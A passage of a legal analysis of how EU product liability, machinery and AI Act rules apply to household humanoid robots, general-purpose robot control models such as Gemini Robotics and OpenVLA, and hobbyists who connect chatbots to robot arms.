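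The maker is responsible for the updates it supplies whether or not they are substantial modifications, so the classification matters to the injured friend mainly because of time limits. A right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product first went on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. The classification could also matter to a family that bought a humanoid in autumn 2026, under the old liability rules. If a 2027 update substantially modifies the robot, there is a good argument that the new rules apply from then on.

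A company that buys used humanoids, installs a different model and resells them becomes the manufacturer if the modification is substantial and the original maker didn't authorise it. A company that sells a "cooking pack" for families to install themselves doesn't become the robot's manufacturer this way, because it never sells the robot. It is still liable for the pack if the pack is defective, since software is itself a product. The robot's maker shares that liability only if it consented to the pack. Presenting the pack as part of the robot would count as consent, but leaving a port open or failing to forbid such packs would not.

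### The law that governs the friend's claim

The new Directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the new law nor the old one. Since 1X doesn't plan to sell NEO outside the US before 2027, any NEO sold new in the EU will come under the new rules. The G1s that European dealers have already sold remain under the 1985 directive.

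Unlike a regulation, the new Directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and all member states must adopt theirs by 9 December 2026. Some may well be late. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that in September the Commission opened proceedings against nearly all member states for missing deadlines on other directives. A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until national law does, so if the friend lives in a country that is late, she may have to sue under the older national law, which the court would interpret as far as possible in line with the Directive.

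Under the new rules, she can claim without being the buyer, because any natural person injured by a defective product can. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She can recover her medical costs, her lost income and the price of her ruined shirt, as well as compensation for pain if national law provides for it. The family can't use the Directive to claim for the robot itself. The Directive also doesn't cover invasions of privacy, which some visitors may think a robot with a camera is more likely to cause than injury.

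She does have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

### What the visitor may expect of the robot

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and how it could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter that the guest distrusted the robot.

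Intended purpose is only one part of foreseeable use, which under Recital 46 covers the use stated by the manufacturer, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. The second matters for humanoids because a robot with two arms, five-fingered hands and the height of an adult has a design that suggests it can do what an adult does in a kitchen, whatever is in the manual. Under Recital 31, foreseeable use also includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as misuse by inattentive machine users or children, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

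So Legit's sentence that the user "assumes full responsibility" wouldn't protect a maker against a claim by the friend, and neither would the "not for under-18s" rule if a child were hurt. The maker's advertising counts against it, because selling a robot as soft, safe and made for the home raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

It is hard to say how high that level is. The maker could argue that its robot spills boiling water on people less often than humans do. If courts accept that comparison, the friend needs to show that the robot was clumsier than a careful person would have been. If they compare the robot with other appliances instead, one bad scald may be enough, since people don't expect an appliance to scald a guest. The Directive doesn't specify which comparison to use. The appliance comparison seems closer to its wording, which is about the safety of the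 product and not the skill of the person it replaces, but the fact that people bought the robot because it works like a person is a reason to compare it with one.

### Logs, disclosure and presumptions

The friend knows that water came out of a pan, but the maker has the camera images, the commands, the model version and the test records for the cooking update. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence, and even to compile a readable document from it. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The maker can also ask for evidence that she holds, such as a video on her phone.

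Courts must also presume a defect in certain situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Recital 46 includes products without the logging that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, like a glass bottle that explodes.
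- Proving the defect is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, in particular for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Arguing an obvious malfunction won't help much in the pasta case, because the robot stopped as designed. The argument fits better with a scenario in a US legal article on Mondaq, in which a home robot misinterprets a child's movement, extends an arm and cuts the child's face. It might not fit the June kick, because the robot was performing a kick at the time and may have done it perfectly. The parties would dispute whether the fault lay with a robot that didn't notice the child or with an organiser who let the child stand too close. The Directive doesn't cover the organiser's carelessness, but national negligence law would.

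Arguing that the maker breached a safety requirement is more promising for the friend, and the declared intended use matters again here. If the maker declared "household tasks", that includes cooking, so machinery law required an assessment of the risks from hot liquids. A technical file without one is evidence of a breach. A vague declaration therefore makes the friend's case easier, because it increases the number of hazards the maker should have considered.

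If her other arguments fail, she can rely on the complexity of the AI system. The court can't require her to explain how the system works, or even how its characteristics make her case hard to prove. She only has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can still contest everything, including whether the difficulty of proof is excessive, but she doesn't need to hire an expert to analyse the neural network.

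### The robot maker

The maker is the most natural defendant because it is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component it built in or allowed others to supply.

A manufacturer stays liable for software that remains within its control, so it can't escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that the October update introduced the defect. Nor can it shift the blame to the family member who asked for the pasta, because the family is a third party to the friend's claim, and a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The manufacturer could reduce its liability if the friend had been at fault herself, or if a child in her care had pushed the robot.

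Contract terms won't protect the manufacturer either. 1X's pre-order terms limit its total liability to the $200 deposit, but only as far as the law permits, and 1X will present separate terms at purchase. Article 15 of the Directive prevents any contract from limiting liability towards the injured person, and the friend never signed one.

The maker could also plead what is usually called the development risk defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the maker's engineers knew. Companies whose products contain neural networks will be tempted to use this defence, since they can honestly argue that no test would have revealed how the model would behave in a particular home at a particular time. But researchers have been publishing examples of robots spilling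 and pouring in the wrong place for some time. For a connected robot, the relevant period also extends beyond the sale, because the maker keeps control as long as it can send updates. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

The defence might succeed for a truly new kind of failure, depending on the country. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and they may introduce new exclusions for specific kinds of product.

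The maker's remaining argument is that the robot wasn't defective. The maker can point out that safety engineers recommend stopping near people, that the pan was too full and that any cook could have spilled it. This argument has a real chance if the maker can also produce a risk assessment covering hot liquids, a tested way of stopping with a full pan and a record showing that the robot followed it. Without those documents, the argument would probably fail, because boiling water is a foreseeable hazard of cooking pasta.

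### The model supplier

For chores, NEO runs on Redwood, a model made by 1X, so 1X would be both the robot's maker and the model's supplier. Other makers will rent a general-purpose model from another company, and the friend could then sue that company as well.

The supplier might first deny that it sold a product. Under the Directive, information isn't a product but software is, even if it runs in a data centre and the customer only connects to it. The supplier could therefore describe its model as a file of numbers, or the model's output as text, but neither description is convincing for a model that issues function calls to a robot. The Directive also treats a digital service as a component if the robot couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17 gives the example of a voice assistant that controls other products.

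A better defence is Article 11(1)(f), under which the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. This defence should succeed in the pasta case. The model's plan to carry the pan to the sink was sensible, and the water spilled because of a sudden stop that the robot maker designed. The result might be different if the model had classified a steaming pan as cold and the robot maker had reasonably relied on that.

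Even then, a court would have to decide when a general-purpose model is defective. All models make mistakes, and a supplier that offers one for any use hasn't promised any particular accuracy in recognising hot pans. The supplier will argue that the robot maker should have added a thermometer. The friend will reply that the supplier knew its model was moving robots around people's homes. A supplier that advertises its model for robotics will find that argument harder to answer than one whose customer connected the robot without telling anyone.

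She has a practical reason to sue the supplier too, even if that claim is weak. The Directive regulates disclosure by the parties to the case but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If only the supplier recorded what the model received and returned, suing it may be the surest way to get that record. The court can hold each company liable for the full amount, and the companies can then divide it between themselves. A small software company can agree in advance with the robot maker that the maker won't recover anything from it, but that agreement doesn't affect the friend's claim.

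Osborne Clarke suggests that liability might also extend to data annotators and algorithm trainers. That seems doubtful for a firm that only labelled images of pans, because it supplied information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product.

### The importer

If the maker is in China or the US, the friend may have trouble collecting the money even if she wins a judgment against it. She can therefore claim from the company that first put the robot on the EU market, or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the firm that stores and ships the robots for the maker is liable. An ordinary dealer is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the dealer doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

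A German shop that orders ten G1s directly from Unitree and sells them in Germany has placed them on the EU market, which makes it an importer even if it doesn't think of itself as one. In its *G1 User Manual*, the dealer MYBOTSHOP offers its own information and materials for research and development only, and its services "AS IS". These terms may matter between the dealer and its customer, but they can't limit a claim by someone the robot has injured.

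Article 11(2) removes the importer's most appealing defence, that the robot was fine when it arrived, if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. It removes this defence from every economic operator, not just the manufacturer. The importer did not test the October update and had no way to block it. Read literally, though, the article leaves the importer liable, for up to ten years after the sale, for updates that someone else writes and sends, and may never tell it about.

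This is harsh on the importer, but the alternative would be harsher on the friend, who had even less say in the update. The importer can recover the money from the maker under national law if the maker still exists and can pay. Before importing its first humanoid, a small dealer would be wise to get an indemnity and insurance, and to ask the maker what the robot will be able to do in two years.

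## A robot control model offered to any developer

Unlike an importer of humanoids, which knows which robots it has brought into the EU, the supplier of a robot control model may not know whether a customer has connected the model to a desktop arm or a full-sized humanoid. But it made the model for robots, so it should expect customers to move robots with it. The AI Act places duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, and an integrator might hope that these duties would reveal how such a model behaves on real hardware.

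### Google's robot models and one to download

Google DeepMind released a new family of robot models on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces its three members:

- Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid, including its legs and five-fingered hands.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a more compact vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself. It can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.
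- Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") plans tasks and talks to people, but leaves the movements to other software.

Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's programming interface, while only selected partners and testers can get the other two models. ER 2 can work without them. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model can call any vision-language-action model or robot function that a developer declares as a tool. In their demonstration, it makes Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot fetch a snack. A developer with other hardware could replace Spot's functions with those of their own robot.

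Anyone can download OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. Developers can run it on their own computers and train it further. The model dates from 2024 and is old, but the researchers published enough figures to compare it with the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

### "Completely at your own risk"

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) include a "Hardware Safety" clause for models that can control robots. Google warns that it hasn't tested these models with every make of robot and gives no warranty of their safety. The customer agrees to operate any connected hardware safely and "completely at your own risk". Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, also makes the user responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe.

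The customer must also agree not to use the models for safety-critical work. This includes any area "where safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, the ban covers most robots strong enough to be useful. For example, a factory that fences off its robot arms has vital safety protocols, and a malfunctioning arm can damage property.

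Yet Google advertises the models for much wider use. Parada describes a humanoid cleaning up a room and writes about making robots useful "in our homes and workplaces". If ER 2 were an AI system, such a contradiction would count against Google under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI. Google's ban on uses that need a medical device regulator's approval is much clearer, and the maker of a surgical robot would know at once that it applies.

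The launch material also comes close to offering a safety function. Parada writes that ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone gets too close, and calls this "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". If Google intended ER 2 for that job, machinery law could treat the model itself as a safety component. Google could reply that its terms forbid safety-critical use, and that Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in an earlier version as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". That reply would probably succeed, because machinery law defines intended use by the instructions, not the advertising. But an integrator who had read only the announcement could easily build a cell that relies on ER 2 alone to stop the arm.

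OpenVLA's code is available under the MIT licence, a short standard text that provides software "as is" and doesn't mention robots. OpenVLA has no user accounts, so its developers can't stop a careless user by closing one.

### The Commission's test for a general-purpose model

The generality that makes a model general-purpose under the AI Act isn't easy to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

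- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

The number of operations grows with both model size and the amount of training data, so one threshold can cover both. The Commission considers 10²³ operations typical for a model with a billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

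The test is only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the figure because it decided that several of its smaller examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, weren't representative. The threshold does not appear to have changed since. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025.

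### OpenVLA in numbers

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission suggests a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenVLA's developers started from Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They used the 7-billion-parameter version, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. This is just under the final threshold and far above the one in the draft. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, and adding 30% gives about 1.1 × 10²³, which is above the final threshold, so the estimate is not precise enough to show whether Llama 2 exceeds it.

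The developers then trained the model on robot data, using 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 14 days. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed in use. The Commission's example for the A100 uses 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. With those values, the robot training took about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Even at full utilisation, the figure would be only 2.3 × 10²².

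A company that trains someone else's general-purpose model to control robots may become the provider of the modified model, depending on how much training it does. The Commission considers the company the provider only if the modification is significant. An indicator of this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

| OpenVLA's training | Operations | Relevant limit |
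|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the base model | 8.4 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| Robot training | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² (a third of the base) |
| Both together | 9.6 × 10²² | 10²³ |

OpenVLA therefore stays below every limit, though not by much. The total leaves out two image-processing parts that other researchers had already trained, and including them could bring the total above 10²³.

Google doesn't publish the figures needed for a similar calculation on its current robot models. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model's official data sheet or "model card", names Gemma, Google's family of smaller models, as the base but gives no parameter or token counts. But small language models can now easily exceed the threshold. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which makes 3.7 × 10²³ operations. A robotics company could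 give that model ten times as much robot training as OpenVLA received and stay just below a third of that figure.

If a modifier can't determine or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk, the category for the most advanced models. An integrator who adapts a model with 200 demonstrations will use far less compute than either figure.

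The share of compute is a poor measure of change in robotics. OpenVLA's developers used about 14% of the original compute to turn a model that could only produce text into one that can move a robot arm. That is a very significant change in what the model can do, and significant change is the Commission's actual criterion. A case-by-case assessment could therefore make such a modifier the provider despite the one-third rule. But the modifier would have model duties only if the new model were still general-purpose, which is doubtful if it can only produce movements.

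### When the output is only movement

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text as the model's only output. The company's page for the previous vision-language-action model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists both text and actions. On-Device 2 outputs only "robot actions as numerical values".

| Model | Output | Does it meet the output condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text, including function calls | Yes |
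| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Text and movements | Yes |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Movements | No |
| OpenVLA | Movements | Probably not, although its base model can write |

ER 2 is almost certainly a general-purpose AI model, because Google built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a large language model whose training compute must be well above 10²³ floating-point operations.

A supplier of a movement-only model could compare it with two of the Commission's examples of models outside the rules, one that plays chess and one that models "weather patterns or physical systems". The comparison is weak because those models each do one kind of thing, whereas On-Device 2 accepts instructions in ordinary language and Google offers it for "general-purpose robotic manipulation". The Commission includes text-to-image models because they can produce a wide range of pictures. The case for including a model that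 turns text into movements is at least as strong, since folding a shirt and tightening a screw are more obviously distinct tasks than drawing a cat and drawing a dog. The exception for versatile models could therefore apply, although few suppliers will voluntarily say that it covers their model.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in biology in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 designs proteins, and they argue that it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. They want its provider to be required to assess and reduce that risk. But those duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and under the guidelines ESM3 doesn't seem to be general-purpose because it doesn't generate human language.

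The paper's compute figure for the smallest version of ESM3 looks wrong. The paper gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ training operations, ten times the threshold, but it also lists 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, for which the Commission's formula produces only about 6.5 × 10²¹. Unless the training repeated the data more than a hundred times, the higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The blind spot would still exist for that version, but the small version, which anybody can download, would have used too little compute to meet the test.

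Robot models are in some ways easier to bring within the rules than ESM3, which receives no human language, according to Qureshi and colleagues. But Annex XIII of the AI Act, which the Commission uses to designate models with systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs and doesn't mention movements.

On-Device 2 might also be covered as a version of Gemma. The Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. Google made both models, so On-Device 2 could legally count as a version of Gemma, with the same duties for Google, even though it can't generate text. A start-up that downloaded Gemma and gave it the same robot training would instead be a modifier, and would probably have no model duties. The Commission doesn't discuss this case. Google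 could argue that its robot model is too different from Gemma to be the same model, or that supplying it to selected testers doesn't yet place it on the market.

The output condition may also encourage suppliers to build models that are harder to check. On its safety page, Google DeepMind describes version 1.5's ability to reason in words as a way to make the model's decisions more transparent. A supplier that removed the output in words would lose that transparency and might also escape the duties.

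### Documents for the integrator

Article 53 mainly requires the supplier of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build the model into AI systems, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only the documentation for other companies is of much use to an integrator deciding where to put a safety fence around a robot.

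Annex XII of the AI Act requires that documentation to cover the format of inputs and outputs, the acceptable uses and, where applicable, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. The supplier must also describe the tasks that the model is intended to perform, which is the closest thing to a declared purpose in the rules for models. This description doesn't have to be specific. The phrase "a variety of tasks on bi-arm robots", from On-Device 2's model card, would probably be enough.

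The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to comply with the AI Act. The requirement doesn't mention machinery law. Machine builders still seem to need some information about how the model behaves on robots, because they can't have a good understanding of its limitations without it. This applies even though the July 2026 amendment left them with few duties under the AI Act, which a supplier might cite as a reason to give them little documentation.

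An integrator who doesn't get the documentation can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint. The Office could do little about such complaints until it began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. It can now demand information, evaluate the model itself and impose fines with the same general ceiling as those for breaches of Article 25. Suppliers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

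### Open weights and fewer documents

A supplier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and it loses these exemptions if the model has systemic risk.

Many downloadable models don't qualify for the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, the supplier can't charge for it, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. The Commission rules out research-only licences and licences with extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users. OpenVLA's weights derive from Llama 2, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate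 permission. If OpenVLA were a general-purpose AI model, its developers would therefore probably have to write the documentation even though anyone can download it.

The Commission allows licences to restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate. A supplier could therefore forbid using its model in surgery and keep the exemption. A ban as broad as Google's would be harder to justify because it could exclude most robots.

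An integrator loses less through this exemption than it might seem, because the public information about an open-source model must still cover its capabilities, its limitations and how to build it into a system. The integrator can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes, which no document can guarantee for a hosted model. When Google launched ER 2 at the end of July 2026, its developer guide announced that ER 1.6 would shut down at the end of August. Switching means changing the model's name in the software, but an integrator that had spent half a year testing a robot cell with ER 1.6 would have had about a month to test it again.

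### Systemic risk and broken bones

Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If Gemini 3.5 Flash took more than that to train, ER 2 probably has systemic risk too, because Google developed it from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

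The 10²⁵ threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. A higher threshold could free some suppliers of robot models from Article 55, even if their models were controlling more robots than before.

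The risk assessments are mostly about dangers other than a robot injuring someone. Xinhua lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A robot that scalds one guest doesn't fit any of these, but thousands of robots that start spilling boiling water after the same update might count as a systemic risk, because the definition covers harm to health and safety that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

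The duty to report incidents is more useful. The Commission interprets it to cover a malfunction of the model that directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health. So if a model with systemic risk misjudges a distance and a robot arm breaks a worker's leg, the supplier has to document the accident and report it to the AI Office. But it doesn't have to warn the other integrators who use the same model. The supplier may also never learn of the accident if it sees only camera images and function calls, which don't always show that somebody was hurt.

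### What a success rate leaves out

A machine builder needs to know how often the model will command a dangerous movement on a particular arm with a particular gripper, and what the arm will do if someone blocks the camera. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 specifically requires the supplier to measure this. The amended Article 25 mentions failure modes, but it doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

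Google's published results mainly cover whether the robot completes its task. According to its model card, On-Device 2 had a success rate of 75.6% on a Dexmate robot and 53.3% on an SO101 arm, both new to the model. Its predecessor reached 33.3% and 6.7%. But the card doesn't describe how the failed attempts went wrong. A gripper that stops short of a cup and one that knocks it into someone's lap both count as failures, but only the second is dangerous. Google tracked collision rates on specific robots, but the card doesn't include them. The only limitations the card lists are difficulty with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints.

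The figures for ER 2 are also hard to use in a risk assessment. Hansen and Xu tested how well the model finds the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for tidying up toys, but a robot that pours boiling water for an extra second may overfill the cup. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but they don't say how often it would fail to stop in a thousand hours of work.

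Suppliers have a reasonable excuse for some of this. Google can't test ER 2 on a robot that a customer hasn't built yet, and the same wrong command may be harmless on one arm and dangerous on another. The integrator has to test the model and robot together, and should follow the advice in On-Device 2's model card to add separate controllers and safety mechanisms designed for the hardware. But Google could publish the collision rates it has already measured, which wouldn't prove that anyone else's robot is safe but would help an integrator decide what to test first.

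## A hobbyist who connects a chatbot to a robot arm

An integrator can spend months testing a model and a robot together before anyone works near them, but a hobbyist will more likely switch the robot on and see what happens. Suppose that in February 2027 a nurse buys a small robot arm kit for a few hundred euros and screws the arm to her desk. She downloads free code that drives the motors and lets a commercial AI assistant move the arm through function calls. She repairs old radios as a hobby and wants the arm to hand her tools, including a hot soldering iron.

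### From a day in a warehouse to ten minutes

People without robotics training often get stuck on the first step, connecting a computer to the robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI model helps with this. In August 2025, eight of the company's employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team that could use its model Claude, while the other four had only the internet. Both teams first steered their robot with the manufacturer's controls. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot, get data from its camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer it, and make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

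The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither robot fetched the ball on its own. The benefit can't be estimated precisely from this experiment because it had only two teams, and their members were unusual in using Claude every day.

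The Claude team also nearly caused an accident. It told its robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off, and a hobbyist working alone would have nobody else there to do that.

By June 2026, the model needed little human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second round in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the 2025 team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model still couldn't fetch the ball, because it knocked the ball around with too little control.

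Connecting a robot is much easier than running it sensibly in a home. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chat models could deliver butter using a small wheeled robot. The study was done for Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI models in real-world jobs. Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks, such as working out which bag held the butter or completing the whole delivery within fifteen minutes. Three people also did the tasks, steering the same robot with the same tools. They succeeded 95% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. When the person waiting for the butter had moved, no model ever noticed this and asked where they were.

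The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels. Even then, a model that was trying to warn people about some stairs drove the robot closer to take a picture, and the robot went over the edge.

Suppliers have replaced the models since these 2025 results, so we can infer little about a current assistant from the scores. The difficulty with the stairs may last longer because, as Sharrock and colleagues point out, nobody can list every physical limit of a complex robot in a prompt. The nurse's assistant will have no information about how far her robot arm reaches, or whether the object in its gripper is hot, unless she mentions it or the model infers it from a picture.

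More recent tests include a simulated arm. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that chat models choosing each movement themselves completed 0 to 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did much better when a ready-made vision-language-action model proposed the movements, although every chat model still did worse than that model did alone. A pointer that reported which object was at a given spot, and how far away it was, also raised the strongest model's success rate from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. A hobbyist who adds tools like these can therefore make an arm far more capable in one evening without changing the chat model.

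One model controlling a real robot dog classified a small bin as safely to the left, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with one leg. Another model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door. Researchers stopped the robot both times.

### Building a machine and changing one

The AI Act's exclusion for purely personal, non-professional activity covers only deployers. A provider can be someone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, and putting into service includes "own use". So the nurse might be the provider of the system on her desk, but this would have little practical effect. The system is unlikely to be high-risk, because no outside body has to assess an ordinary arm, and she doesn't need to be told that it is an AI because she built it. She could also argue that she hasn't put the arm into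 service under her own name, since it has no name on it.

Machinery law is much stricter with her. Under the 2006 directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2019), a manufacturer can be someone who makes a machine "for his own use". Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) keeps that rule, and under Recital 35 such a person should fulfil all the related obligations. Before using the arm, the nurse would have to go through the same procedure as the maker of a table saw, from the risk assessment to the CE mark, and write instructions even though she is the only user.

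Very few hobbyists are probably doing this. Inspectors are also unlikely to check, because the EU's market surveillance rules give them the power to enter business premises, which don't include a hobbyist's bedroom.

Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, a non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use doesn't become its manufacturer. If the nurse's brother buys a finished humanoid, installs another model and removes the speed limits, he has none of the manufacturer's duties that the nurse has for a robot arm that can barely lift a bag of sugar. There is no good safety reason for this difference. Legislators probably had factories in mind when they wrote the rule on own-use machines, and people improving their lawnmowers when they wrote the exemption.

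In its guide to the old directive, the European Commission accepts that a maker may test a machine for "a short and limited period" before its first real use, so the nurse might reply that she is still testing. But the guide also warns against using the test period for production, and an arm that hands over tools during an actual repair is doing real work. She could argue instead that she never put the arm into service, because the law defines that as the first use for an intended purpose and she never fixed one. A court would probably reject this argument, as it would for a vaguely described factory cell.

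The new guide doesn't help yet. None of the four chapters that IBF Solutions lists deals with own-use machines or with substantial modification.

### A kit, a machine or a box of motors

Whether the nurse has built a machine or only changed one depends on what she bought.

| What the seller supplies | Likely status | The buyer's position |
|---|---|---|
| All the parts of an arm, with a gripper and software for picking up small objects | Machinery | A user, who may modify the arm for herself |
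| An arm without a tool or task, meant only for building into something else | Partly completed machinery | Manufacturer of the finished machine |
| An arm for children under 14 to play with | Toy | A user |
| Separate motors, brackets and circuit boards | Consumer products | Manufacturer of whatever she builds |

The definition of machinery has no minimum size, strength or voltage, so even a desktop arm can qualify. An unassembled kit with everything needed for one particular arm probably qualifies too. The definition refers to an "assembly" of linked parts, and a seller could argue that a bag of screws and motors isn't one, but then any maker could avoid the law by leaving the last screws to the customer. A machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw still counts as machinery.

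Machinery sold to the public should also be designed with consumers' lack of experience in mind (Recital 11), and it must come with the essential safety information on paper (Article 10).

Many kits are not partly completed machinery. If the finished kit can sort coloured blocks with the software supplied, it already has a specific application. A seller may still prefer the label because it makes the customer the manufacturer of the finished machine. This works between companies, but here it would leave a hobbyist such as a nurse with duties that the seller is much better able to perform.

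Toy law covers products intended, even if not exclusively, for play by children under 14. The European Commission interprets toy law as replacing the old machinery directive for these products, and more specific laws likewise take precedence over the new Machinery Regulation. Equipment for supervised teaching in schools, such as science kits, is usually not a toy. A seller can't avoid toy law by labelling a product "14+" if it is obviously meant for younger children.

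Many arms have open designs, so a hobbyist can print the frame at home and order motors from different shops, none of which has sold a robot. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers products that consumers are likely to use and deals with risks that more specific laws leave open. A company selling the motors under its own name must analyse their risks, consider other products that people will foreseeably connect to them, and keep technical documents. A shop that advertises a motor for home-built arms should therefore consider the risk of trapped fingers as well as overheating.

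This Regulation doesn't require a CE mark or treat someone who builds a product for their own use as a manufacturer. Changes that consumers make for themselves don't count as substantial modifications. When a kit is machinery, machinery law applies instead of most of the Regulation, but the Regulation's rules on online marketplaces and recalls still apply.

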